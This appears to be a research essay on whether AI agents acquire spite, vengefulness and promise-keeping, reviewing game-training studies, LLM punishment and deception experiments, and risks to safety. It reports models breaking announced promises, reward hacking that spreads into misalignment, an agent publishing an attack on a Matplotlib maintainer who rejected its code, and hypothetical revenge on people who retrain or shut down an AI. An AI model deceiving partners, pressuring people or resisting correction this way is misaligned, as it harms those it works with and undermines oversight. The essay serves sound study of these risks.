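Agents trained with Advantage Alignment deter greed. A player dividing items with one of them earns 102.7 points by always cooperating and 86.5 by always being greedy, whereas greed against a cooperator would earn 141.7. When the researchers used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a new model against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent in Trust-and-Split, the new model learned to cooperate.

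The retaliation is also fairly mild. In a sample game of Trust-and-Split, the agent answered a greedy request in round 7 with one of its own, then resumed cooperating in round 9, after its partner had. In a sample game of dividing items, it retaliated for two rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, it defected once and then forgave. These are only single games, but they look more like tit-for-tat than grim trigger, the policy of never cooperating again after a defection. One reason may be that the agents practised against older versions of themselves, some of which presumably still defected, so training kept testing how they responded to defection.

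The agents treated cooperative partners worse if those partners never retaliated, taking more than a fair share and earning 134 points to the partner's 102.7. This suggests that they cooperate partly because their partners can retaliate, since a person who felt bound to be fair would have no reason to treat a defenceless partner worse.

Training didn't always succeed. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. When the researchers tried the method on Olmo, a model from a different family, all three runs broke down and the model produced malformed text. Instructing an untrained model to play tit-for-tat couldn't replace training, because it worked reasonably well in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the other two games.

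### Would these agents punish at a loss?

The three games don't show whether agents would punish others at a cost to themselves, because the way to punish someone is always to take more for oneself. For example, a player who asks for more hats never gets fewer hats. The agents could never give up a point to remove three from someone else, as people do in public goods games, or refuse money, as responders do in the ultimatum game.

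The Advantage Alignment formula gives a reason to expect that they might. The term it adds to the ordinary update depends on how the agent has done so far, so it rewards retaliation even when no rounds remain. The harmful act in the earlier example, which took 1 point from the agent and 3 from its opponent, would still get a positive score in the last round.

Training that selects whole policies would reinforce revenge at a loss to the agent if the game allowed such revenge. The trained agent would then punish in a last round without calculating any benefit, much as Güth's reciprocators do. Piche and colleagues didn't test this. One could test it by letting the trained agent give up some of its own reward after the last round to reduce its opponent's, and comparing what it does to an opponent who had defected and one who had not.

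In three runs of the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with the full method averaged 2.96 points a round. If both players had defected in the tenth round of every game, the average could not have exceeded 2.8, so they both defected in that round in at most about one game in five. A calculating player who knew that the tenth round was the last would have defected in it. The agents may have had a habit of cooperating even when it no longer benefited them, or they may not have known when the game would end.

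The weight given to the extra term also matters. Piche and colleagues warn that if it is too large, agents can raise the term by doing badly themselves. The term is a product, so two negative results make it positive. An agent whose own results have been poor therefore increases the term whenever its opponent also does poorly, and training can start to favour games in which both sides lose. The researchers avoided this by choosing the smallest weight that reliably prevented greedy play. A developer who raised the weight to get tougher negotiators could end up training for mutual harm.

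### From one game to other situations

A disposition should show up outside the game that produced it. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a language model to maximise its own points in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative partner, and it learned to defect. In other tests, including a dictator game, the trained model was consistently more selfish than it had been before training.

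Jiao and colleagues provide the closest direct evidence that training in a game changes how a language model treats others elsewhere, but the change was towards selfishness rather than spite. One of their tests measures social value orientation, the weight people give to others' payoffs. It distinguishes individualists, who ignore those payoffs, from competitors, who want to lower them, and they report a shift towards individualism. The model also had no occasion for revenge during training, because its partner was cooperative.

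Training in contests seems more likely to produce spite, since one player's gain is the other's loss. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models to play tic-tac-toe, simplified poker and a negotiation game against themselves. The winner of each game scored 1 and the loser −1, and both scored 0 for a draw. One model's average on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent, although the training consisted only of games.

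The negotiation game is the most relevant to spite. Trade normally benefits both sides, but scoring it by wins and losses turns it into a contest. Suppose the player who gains more wins, and a trade would give one player 2 points and the other 3. The player offered 2 would accept if it wanted points, but would refuse if it had been trained on wins and losses, because accepting means losing and refusing means a draw. This is the relative selection that favours rejecting low offers, and it acts on a model that can also negotiate outside the game.

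Liu and colleagues also tested the models on seven unfamiliar games, but none of their tests measured whether the models had become more willing to hurt others, so the results show neither punishing behaviour nor a disposition to punish. Some habits learned in contests did carry over to other tasks. The researchers found examples of the models solving mathematics problems with case-by-case analysis and expected-value calculations from the games. A habit of treating the other side's gain as one's own loss might also carry over, or it might stay confined to games.

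### An unpublished experiment on spite

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) reports that its researchers investigated whether reinforcement learning on constant-sum games, where the players' scores always add up to the same total, generalizes to spitefulness. The work was unpublished at the time. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation (2025), which gave the project £74,344, the researchers also studied whether a model is more likely to acquire a goal such as spite during reinforcement learning if its earlier training data contains more behaviour that fits the goal.

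A year later, the results had still not appeared. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) lists five publications from its work on AI personalities, none of them about constant-sum games, and the center's *Research* page, which covers its output up to December 2026, adds none on that subject. Little can be inferred from this about what the experiments found. Mia Taylor, who held the grant, left the organization in August 2025, which could have delayed publication whatever the result. Researchers also tend not to publish experiments that find no effect, so the lack of a publication is at least as consistent with a negative result as with a worrying one.

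The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* lists spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness among the most concerning traits. It proposes that language models learn personas, which are bundles of traits that tend to occur together in human writing. Strengthening one trait may then bring out the others. If so, a model rewarded for beating opponents might become more vindictive because ruthless competitors in books and films are often vindictive, even if vindictiveness never increased its reward.

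### How far does narrow training spread?

Some narrow training changes how a model behaves in general. Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave malicious advice about unrelated matters and said that AI should enslave humans. In some tests, up to half of the answers were harmful in this way. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. Training on milder material can have a similar effect. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to cheat on harmless tasks such as writing poems, and then encouraged users to poison their husbands.

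The models recommended harming people who had neither provoked them nor broken an agreement with them, which resembles generalized spite rather than punishment. The results don't establish that the models have a settled wish to harm, because a model may be imitating a villain.

The apparent reason for an act also matters. Models trained to write insecure code for a user who wanted it for a computer security class did not become misaligned. Training on games might be similarly harmless, since people beat their friends at chess without becoming crueler, and a model's training data includes many descriptions of such people. This reasoning applies less to a contest that looks like a real negotiation in which a customer loses money.

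Both experiments trained models to copy examples, whereas agents in games learn by reinforcement. Behavior learned by reinforcement seems to spread less reliably to other situations. Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat in its own training environments became broadly misaligned. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with openly available models. These models reliably learned to cheat but became misaligned only in some cases.

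In a further replication in 2026, researchers trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on a wide range of programming tasks that the models could pass by cheating. Both learned to cheat and also did so in new programming tasks. GPT-OSS-120B often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. But the models showed almost no harmful behaviour elsewhere, even though training them to copy harmful examples could make them broadly misaligned. The researchers also told the models during training that cheating was evil, to test whether disobeying would make them behave harmfully elsewhere, but this made no difference. None of these experiments gave the models an opportunity to punish anyone.

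In both this replication and the work of Jiao and colleagues, models applied what they had learned to similar situations. Models that learned to cheat on some programming tasks also cheated on others, and models that learned to be selfish in one game about payoffs were also selfish in another. On this evidence, an agent that learns to retaliate in one market is more likely to retaliate in another market than to become vindictive in ordinary conversation.

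Reinforcement learning can have broader effects when it targets a trait directly. OpenAI rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements on dozens of tests, including in areas the training had not covered. The gains persisted when testers tried to undo them. A developer who rewarded keeping promises in many realistic settings might therefore get an agent that keeps them more generally, and rewarding threats might generalize just as well.

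### Do early lessons last?

Developers train a model in several stages, so a disposition learned in games must persist through later stages to appear in the finished model. Macé and colleagues say that evidence on how goals from early training affect later ones would help them decide whether developers can reliably influence an agent's goals.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 small networks to find objects in mazes. Twelve learned to seek a single object, such as a red cross, and the other 96 then trained on a second object. The researchers let each network choose between pairs of objects, many of them unfamiliar, in 276 kinds of maze.

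The agents' choices were fairly consistent. In about 90 per cent of the pairs held back for checking, a single score for each object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often. Agents kept valuing features of their first goal after training on a second, even when the two goals had nothing in common. When the goals shared a feature, as a red cross and a black cross do, agents valued the shared shape more and the new colour much less than they otherwise would have.

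If something similar happens in games, the order of training matters. If an agent first learns to outdo rivals in contests and then trains on negotiations, where a good result often means doing better than the other side, the second stage could strengthen its wish to outdo others instead of replacing it with a wish for good deals. However, the maze agents had no other players to help or harm, so Brown and Young show that learned goals can persist but don't show that spite or vengefulness does.

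*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models how persistence might depend on experience. Its agent chooses between completing a task and following a rule of conduct, roughly in proportion to how often each has paid off. After 80 cases in which following the rule paid off and 20 in which completing the task did, the agent follows the rule 80 per cent of the time. If only completing the task pays off in later training, that share falls to 50 per cent after 60 more cases. An agent with ten times as much early experience needs 600 more cases to fall that far. But long experience doesn't rule out violations along the way. After 20 new cases, the first agent already breaks the rule a third of the time, up from a fifth.

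Later training can also hide a disposition without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers further trained misaligned models on helpful, honest and harmless answers. The models did better on standard tests as this training increased. But when the researchers added an instruction about coding, which resembled the original harmful training, the models still gave misaligned answers, even after the most retraining. A model that became spiteful in competitive games could seem friendly in conversation but harm a rival in a task that resembled those games, so tests for spite would need to include such tasks.

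## Do today's language models punish, retaliate and keep their word?

Companies train their language models in several stages, and outsiders can rarely tell which stage produced a habit. When a model punishes a cheat, three explanations are plausible. It may be imitating the human writing it first learned to predict, in which people often get angry at cheats. It may be following instructions or playing a persona, a character that a user or developer has described to it. Or training may have selected for punishing because models that punished scored higher. These explanations can overlap, for example when a developer uses reinforcement learning to give a model a friendly character. But they lead us to expect different results when an experimenter changes the wording of a game, the persona or the payoffs.

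### Anger on behalf of strangers

In one experiment, language models punished unfairness far more readily than people did. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested 1,017 people and four models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and o3-mini, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. In each of 60 rounds, a player divided 30 points with a partner and kept between 15 and 20 of them. An observer with 10 points could then spend between 0 and 9 points to wipe out the divider's earnings. The players changed every round, so punishing a divider could not get the observer better treatment later.

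The odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for a person, 35 times as high for GPT-3.5 and 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1. If a person punished in half of the rounds, o3-mini would punish in about 92 per cent of them.

People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as punishing became more expensive. The models punished much more once the divider kept 16 points instead of 15, but their punishment hardly changed beyond that. The price affected them less than it did people, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishing was more expensive. A model that follows such a threshold rule will pay 9 of its 10 points to take 16 from a divider who kept 16 instead of 15. These differences may arise partly because points are worth nothing to a model outside the game, although people earned only 0.01 yuan per point.

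The models behaved more like an outraged bystander, or someone applying a rule that unequal splits deserve punishment, than like someone motivated by envy or spite. Dislike of having less can't explain the pattern, because an observer with 10 points has less than the divider even after an equal split, and the models mostly accepted equal splits. General spite doesn't fit either, because a spiteful observer would punish equal splits too.

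Liu and colleagues also asked participants to rate their feelings on a numerical scale before they decided. Giving a rating made both people and models punish more, and the effect was larger in three of the four models than in people. They conclude that an emotion-like state guides the models' decisions, and that the link is not just a pattern inherited from training text. But imitation of human writing would produce the same result. In that writing, someone who has just described their anger is more likely to strike back, so a model that has just reported a very negative feeling may go on to punish.

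Each model played 1,017 characters with ages, genders and personality scores copied from the human participants, including a score for sensitivity to injustice. Without these characters, the models' emotions and choices were less like people's.

The two models trained to reason before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, responded more than the other two to what they would lose by punishing. Training on problems with correct answers may make models more responsive to payoffs, and another experiment also suggests this. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) changed the ultimatum game so that imitating people would no longer earn the most points. Responders were offered a share of 100 points and received 40 if they rejected it, so a responder who wanted the most points should have rejected every offer below 40.

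The study tested twelve open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Only the one model trained to reason set its threshold for rejecting offers where the payoffs required. Two others moved their thresholds part of the way, and two moved theirs in the wrong direction. Three had no threshold in either version of the game. One model rejected low offers only in the changed game, but it set its threshold where people usually do instead of at 40.

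Imitation explains that last model's behaviour well, but is a weaker explanation for the three models without a threshold, which neither behaved like people nor maximised their points. In another of the study's games, swapping the order in which the prompt listed two actions changed one model's rate of cooperation by 58 percentage points. When a small model rejects an offer, the rejection may therefore reflect the layout of the prompt rather than any motive.

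### Do models retaliate when someone fines them?

Revenge is punishment for an injury to oneself, so a bystander who punishes unfairness is not taking revenge. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, looked for revenge in six Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The models played the public goods game in groups of four, and could pay 1 token to remove 3 from another player.

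The models showed little sign of retaliation. How much a player lost to fines in one round was almost unrelated to how many fines it handed out in the next. The correlation was between −0.13 and +0.12 for every model, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one.

Three of the models tended to fine the players who contributed most. Among people, this antisocial punishment is partly retaliation, but the models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters fined high contributors in the first round, before they had lost anything to fines. The largest model fined low contributors instead. Fines lowered final-round contributions in every group, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, whereas among people fines raised them by about 12 tokens.

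The near-zero correlations are weak evidence that these models lack a taste for revenge, because the models had little information about earlier fines. Teo's prompt for the fining stage listed what each player had contributed, but not what the model had lost to earlier fines. It also said that nobody would know who had fined them. People in the corresponding experiments didn't know who had fined them either, but they knew how much they had lost.

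The contrast with *Outraged AI* still suggests that models imitate outrage on others' behalf more easily than revenge. Human writing is full of people who condemn unfairness towards others, and a model can reproduce their outrage from a description of a single unfair split. To take revenge, a model must also know who harmed it and act on that later. But the two studies tested different models, and only Liu and colleagues gave theirs personalities and asked about their feelings. A better comparison would put the same models through both games and tell them who had fined them.

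Teo also replaced the word "punishment" with "deduction", "fee" or "points". None of these words consistently raised or lowered contributions, so the word "punishment" does not seem to set off a special reaction. How strongly models tended to fine high or low contributors varied a good deal with the wording, and which of the two groups they tended to fine depended on the size of the model. Teo therefore treats this tendency as a pattern that still needs replication.

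### Cooperation in the last round

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The prompt always stated the number of rounds, so nobody could punish a player who defected in the last one. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated in games such as the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game.

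| Model | After the other player cooperated | After the other player defected | In the last of ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 91.7% | 4.1% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 62.8% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano (OpenAI) | 2.1% | 1.0% | Below 2.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54 per cent of the time in each of the first nine rounds, and never in the tenth. A calculating player behaves this way, cooperating only while defection could bring retaliation. The words in the model's explanations also changed, from "trust" and "reputation" in the early rounds to "strategic" and "defect" in the last.

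Affonso suggests that Anthropic's leading models may value cooperation for its own sake, since about 57 per cent of their choices in the last round were cooperative. He acknowledges that they may instead not reason backwards from the end of the game. The table supports a simpler explanation, that Claude Opus 4.6 may play the last round like any other, mostly copying the other player's previous move. If 59 per cent of the other players cooperated in round 9, and the model responded as it did on average, it would cooperate in about 57 per cent of last rounds.

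Copying out of habit would still lose the model points at the end, as keeping a commitment against its interests does. But nobody had promised anything in these games, so they don't show whether the model would treat a promise as binding. Imitating the average person doesn't explain the figure, because people cooperate in only 10 to 20 per cent of last rounds.

Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" because they almost never cooperated after a defection. The Claude models rarely did either, and the leading models played each programmed opponent only once per game. Answering one defection with another can also earn points in the prisoner's dilemma, so these results are not evidence that the Gemini models would give up points to retaliate.

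All of these models learned from large amounts of human text, yet their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. In newer models, the rate fell at one company, from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano, and rose at another, from 8.3 per cent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash. Imitation alone can't account for these differences, so later training probably matters a great deal. The results can't show whether the companies meant to change how their models cooperate or did so by accident while training something else.

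### Breaking announced intentions

Most tests of promise-keeping let a model announce what it will do and then choose in private. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran six one-round games with nine models and found that the models departed from their announcements in about 56.6 per cent of scenarios. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B did so least often, at 29.4 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash most often, at 68.2 per cent. The rate was 56.6 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 63.9 per cent for GPT-5.

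This figure includes changes of mind that hurt nobody. In one game, a group suffers unless at least one member volunteers. If two players have said they will volunteer, one can back out and gain 1 dollar without harming the others. The models took 72.9 per cent of opportunities to benefit themselves at no loss to the group.

They took only 38.4 per cent of opportunities to benefit at the group's expense. In a three-player public goods game, for example, a player who announces a contribution of 5 tokens but gives nothing gains 2.5 tokens, and each of the others loses 2.5.

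The instructions probably account for many of the broken announcements. Each prompt told the model that its goal was to maximise its payout, and a model that obeys will abandon an announcement whenever doing so increases its payout. The experimenters also chose each announcement and told the model it was the model's own. People feel bound mainly by their own word, so an assigned announcement is a weak test of whether a model has a similar disposition. The models still passed up many selfish opportunities, which suggests that something else held them back, although arithmetic mistakes may explain some of the restraint.

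Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, let models write their own announcements. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama-4-Maverick played the same six games in groups of five for ten rounds. In each round, a model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose an action. In the conditions where models broke the most announcements, over 90 per cent of the deviations were already in the private plan.

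GPT-5.2 was an exception in the volunteering game, where only 4.5 per cent of its deviations were in the plan. The prompt may have encouraged planned deception, since it asked models to decide separately what to do and what to say, and again told them to maximise their outcome.

None of the three models kept its word consistently across games under these instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke an announcement in a game where the least hard-working member's effort set the whole group's reward, but it broke 61.9 per cent of its announcements in the volunteering game. Llama-4-Maverick broke between 10.2 and 98.6 per cent, depending on the game.

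A game about a restaurant bill shows why counting broken announcements can mislead. Five diners split the bill equally. An expensive meal costs $8 and is worth $10 to the diner, while a cheap one costs $2 and is worth $5. Each diner comes out $3 ahead if everyone orders the cheap meal and $2 ahead if everyone orders the expensive one. A diner who switches from the cheap meal to the expensive one gains $3.80 and costs each of the others $1.20.

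GPT-5.2 and Llama-4-Maverick both broke more than 96 per cent of their announcements in this game. GPT-5.2 almost always ordered the expensive meal. Groups of Llama-4-Maverick models announced expensive meals but then ordered cheap ones, which left them better off together.

Experience made some models more honest without making them more cooperative. When Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 played together, both at first announced cheap meals and ordered expensive ones. By the fourth round, they truthfully announced the expensive meals. They trusted each other's announcements more after that, but still earned 2 dollars a round, as they had from the start.

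A single Llama model among four Claude models earned only $0.02 a round, compared with $2.62 for each of the others. It tended to order cheap meals after the others said they would, but the others did not keep their word. Before every round, it saw its own notes on how far it could trust each player. The gap in earnings persisted over all ten rounds, whereas a player who wanted revenge, or only money, would have started ordering expensive meals.

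Some promises fail because the model can't carry them out. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 293 requests, such as one for a reminder to pay the rent the next day. Four small open-weight models had no tools and no information about what they could do after the conversation. In 45.9 per cent of their replies, they promised something impossible or claimed to have done it already. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4 per cent.

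The most natural explanation is that the models imitate helpful people, who would say "I'll remind you" and mean it. Telling the small models that they could not act after the conversation reduced the failures by almost half. When the models did have a scheduling tool, describing what they could do made no difference, and they often still promised a reminder without setting one.

### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

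In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both leaders announced an intention and privately chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Opponents backed down after 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which ranged from alerts to strikes. When a model had used nuclear weapons, they backed down 18 per cent of the time.

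Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred opponents. But measuring the threats' effect also requires knowing how often leaders backed down after an ordinary military move. Counting how often leaders backed down also misses those who held back from the start because they feared the response.

The models' announcements were unreliable when the stakes were high. Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced in 84 per cent of its low-level actions, but went further than it had announced in 70 per cent of its mid-level actions and 60 per cent of its most severe ones. Gemini 3 Flash matched its announcements only half the time. Payne interprets Claude's pattern as a deliberate strategy of building trust and then exploiting it, and quotes private reasoning that supports this.

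In simulated crises without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and kept to it, and it lost every game. With a deadline, it won six of eight games, partly because opponents still predicted restraint. The median of its peak escalation in each game rose from 175 to 900 on a 1,000-point scale. In the two games where it reached all-out nuclear war, a random accident built into the simulation had escalated its order to that level.

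No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than surrender, or that the models treat every concession as ruinous for their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the models were playing their assigned roles. The prompts described one leader as unpredictable and told some leaders that their opportunity might not come again, and the leaders of superpowers in books and films seldom surrender. The games show that a model can play a ruthless leader well, but they are weak evidence of how it would handle a dispute without the role.

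### The agent that attacked a Matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, had proposed a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, closed the proposal because the project reserved simple tasks like this one for human newcomers. The agent then published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and of protecting his own position, citing his past contributions to the project as evidence. It later posted an apology.

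At first, nobody outside knew whether a person had written or ordered the post. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and denied requesting it or reading it before it appeared. Shambaugh found that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for more than two days around that time. Software was therefore likely running the account, but a person could still have sent it an instruction. The only direct evidence against this is the operator's denial, and the operator had reason to avoid blame.

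The operator also released the file that described the agent's persona. It contained instructions for the agent to hold strong opinions, stand its ground and not let people intimidate it, but none to attack anyone. The operator could not say where every line had come from, because the agent could edit the file itself.

Persona and imitation together could explain the post. Programmers have written many angry posts about maintainers who reject their work, and a model that has to play a stubborn programmer may write a similar one. There is much less reason to attribute the post to selection during training. The operator reported switching between models from several companies, so it is unclear whose training would be responsible.

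The post could have been revenge, an attempt to pressure Shambaugh into accepting the code, or simply what such a character would write next. The agent also gave up almost nothing to write it, unlike people who punish others in most experiments. Researchers could learn more by giving several models the same rejection many times, with and without the lines about standing firm. If the attacks stopped when those lines were removed, the persona would be the main cause. If they continued with one company's models but not with another's, training would be the more likely cause.

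### Telling the explanations apart

Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs but kept the story, which can reveal imitation. A model that keeps making the usual human choice when the new payoffs no longer reward it is probably imitating its training text. But training that selected for a fixed habit of rejecting low offers could produce the same behaviour. Changing the story while keeping the payoffs helps to separate these explanations, because a model that relies on experiments it has read about may not recognise the game in a new form.

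Varying the instructions matters most for the promise experiments, because broken announcements are hard to interpret when the model has been told to maximise its payout. Researchers could run the same games with no stated goal, with a request to be trustworthy, and with a partner who has already relied on the promise. If a model kept its word only when asked to, it would be following instructions rather than treating its promise as binding.

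Researchers can also look for differences inside the model. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) induced emotions in a small Qwen3 model, either by describing the emotion in the prompt or by adding a pattern associated with it to the model's internal activity. When the prompt described fear, the model refused every gamble, and its reasoning treated fear as something the user wanted to see. When they changed its internal activity instead, it became more cautious but still took the expected winnings into account.

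The all-or-nothing punishment in *Outraged AI* looks more like the emotion that came from a prompt, though the comparison is loose because the models and tasks were different. Researchers could test this directly by using Tak and colleagues' method to weaken the pattern associated with anger while a model decides whether to punish. If the model still punished just as much, anger inside it would be an unlikely cause, whatever it wrote about its feelings.

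Selection is the hardest explanation for outsiders to test, because the test requires versions of the same model from before and after a stage of training. Teo compared contributions this way and found that Qwen models trained only to predict text contributed less in the first round than versions further trained to follow instructions. Developers could do the same for costly punishment, since they keep intermediate versions of their models.

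Even a rise in punishment after training would not show that policy-level selection caused it, because the training might have included examples of punishment to copy. To separate these explanations, a developer could train two copies of one model in the same simulated market. The first copy's customers would learn how it responds to cheating before its score was final, while the second copy's customers would never find out. Each copy would then get a final chance to punish a cheater, in secret and at a loss to itself. If only the first copy did so, its persona and the text it had read could not explain the difference, because the second copy would share both.

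## Would such dispositions in AI help or harm safety?

AI agents will sometimes want something that another agent or a person also wants, and the two sides will then either settle or fight. Vengefulness and promise-keeping affect which happens. Macé and colleagues consider spite dangerous mainly because it makes fighting more attractive.

### How spite makes settlements fail

Suppose two AI agents both claim computing power worth 100. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning all of it and loses 20 either way. Fighting is therefore worth 30 to each on average. Agents that care only about their own results accept any share of at least 30, so they can settle on any split from 30–70 to 70–30.

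Now suppose each agent also dislikes the other's gains and subtracts *s* times the other's result from its own. An agent that receives x values the settlement at x − s(100 − x) and the fight at 30 − 30s. It therefore accepts only if

x ≥ (30 + 70s) / (1 + s)

| Weight each agent puts on the other's loss (s) | Smallest share each accepts | Shares both can agree on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 to 70 |
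| 0.5 | 43.3 | 43.3 to 56.7 |
| 1 | 50 | Only 50 |
| 1.5 | 54 | None |

Milder spite can also cause fights, because agents don't know exactly what the other side will accept. Suppose the first agent can demand 70 or 50. There is a 0.4 probability that the second will accept 30; otherwise it will fight unless it gets 50. If the first agent cares only about itself, demanding 70 is worth 46 on average, so it asks for 50 and they settle. If it has s = 0.5, demanding 70 is worth 31 on average and an even split is worth 25, so it demands 70 and they fight 60 per cent of the time. Compared with an even split, the spiteful agent loses 10 if its demand is refused and gains 30 if it is accepted, while the selfish agent would lose 20 or gain 20.

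Macé and colleagues add that spite could keep well-intentioned AIs from allying against dangerous ones. They also worry about agents that harm others simply because they want to. Macé and colleagues focus on preferences because agents tend to protect their own from change, so a spiteful agent may stay spiteful.

Spite can still benefit an agent if the other side knows about it and isn't spiteful itself. An agent with s = 1 facing one with s = 0 will accept no less than 50, while the other will accept as little as 30. The midpoint of the possible settlements moves from 50 to 60 in the spiteful agent's favour. Policy-level selection could reward this advantage, which disappears once both agents have the same preference.

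### When both sides have committed

Commitments can cause a fight even between agents that feel no spite. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo describes agents that choose purely by future consequences as both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone likely to give in and give in to threats they believe. This draws them into commitment races, in which each tries to commit first even if it has had little time to think.

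In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs alter themselves to punish bullying heavily, but they judge it by different standards of fairness. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

These standards can differ widely. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 units of computing power, and the first can use all of it but the second can use only 50. The Nash solution gives each agent 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each two thirds of the maximum it can use, or 66.7 and 33.3. If the first agent commits to demanding 66.7 and the second to demanding 50, their demands total 116.7 units, more than the 100 available. Removing generalized spite wouldn't prevent this conflict, because both agents punish only what they regard as wrongdoing.

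One objection is that capable agents would see the danger and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early works against the careful thinking this would require. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued in April 2025 that an agent could protect itself by committing before it modelled its opponent. Within days, its writer reported a potentially fatal flaw, which left a narrower proposal to stop slightly incompatible commitments from leading to disaster.

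Making commitments conditional doesn't clearly solve the problem either. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource before either can check what the other has done. Each could promise to back down if the demands clash. But an opponent that knew about this promise could make a high demand and wait for the other to back down, so each has a reason to make its own demand unconditional.

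People rarely end up in such fights, but Kokotajlo argues that the same may not be true of AIs. An AI could bind itself for life by changing its code, which people can't do, and some AIs may be harder to retaliate against than people are. He isn't certain the problem is a big one. His argument applies most strongly to agents that can commit irrevocably faster than others can verify the commitment.

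### Revenge on people who correct an AI

A vengeful agent harms those it sees as wrongdoers, and these might include people who retrain it, restrict it or shut it down. An agent that isn't vengeful may also resist retraining, because retraining could change its goals, but once the retraining is over, it gains nothing by harming the people responsible. A vengeful agent might harm them anyway, so safeguards that rely on an agent having nothing to gain would not stop it.

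Training is unlikely to directly favour this kind of revenge, since developers who see it in a test have a reason to retrain the system. It is more likely to be a side effect of revenge learned elsewhere, for example against customers who cheat. Evidence so far suggests that learned habits spread mostly to similar situations, which makes such a side effect less likely but doesn't rule it out. The closest real case is the agent that attacked a Matplotlib maintainer for rejecting its code, though its persona may explain the attack.

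A 2019 review by Jackson and colleagues, cited by Macé and colleagues, found that people don't seem to think about deterrence when they decide how to take revenge, and sometimes take it in ways that make no sense as deterrence. Training might produce a similar disposition in an AI if a plain wish to punish is simpler to learn than how to work out which punishments are useful.

### Refusing to give in to extortion

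The best argument for some stubbornness in AI is that an agent known to resist extortion will face less of it. An agent that learns only from the consequences of each act is vulnerable to implicit extortion, in which it learns to give in because each refusal leads to a worse outcome than complying would.

Suppose extorters demand 100 and threaten harm worth 150. All of them approach a target known to pay, which loses 100 each time. If the target is known to refuse, only extorters who would carry out their threats anyway approach it. If these make up a share q of extorters, the target loses an average of 150q per extorter, so refusing is better as long as q is below two thirds. If the threatened harm is 1,500, refusing is better only if q is below one fifteenth. A fixed policy of refusing is therefore sensible against ordinary blackmail but risky against threats of catastrophe.

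An agent can refuse extortion without wanting to harm the extorter, because the extorter profits only if the target cooperates. Piche and colleagues had a similar aim when they trained language models to cooperate without being easy to exploit, but their method also taught the models to retaliate.

Theft is different, because a thief profits whether or not the victim agrees. To deter a thief, the victim needs a credible threat of punishment. An agent that expects to meet the thief again can make such a threat because it can calculate that punishing the thief may prevent later thefts. In other cases, courts or the agent's owner can punish the thief on its behalf. Macé and colleagues accept that AI agents should sometimes punish uncooperative behaviour, but they want to preserve deterrence without teaching agents to value the punishment itself.

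### Would less spiteful AI get worse deals?

In the computing power example, an agent that stopped being spiteful would lower the minimum offer it would accept from 50 to 30, and a competitor that knew this could offer it less. If the agent shared human values, people would lose too.

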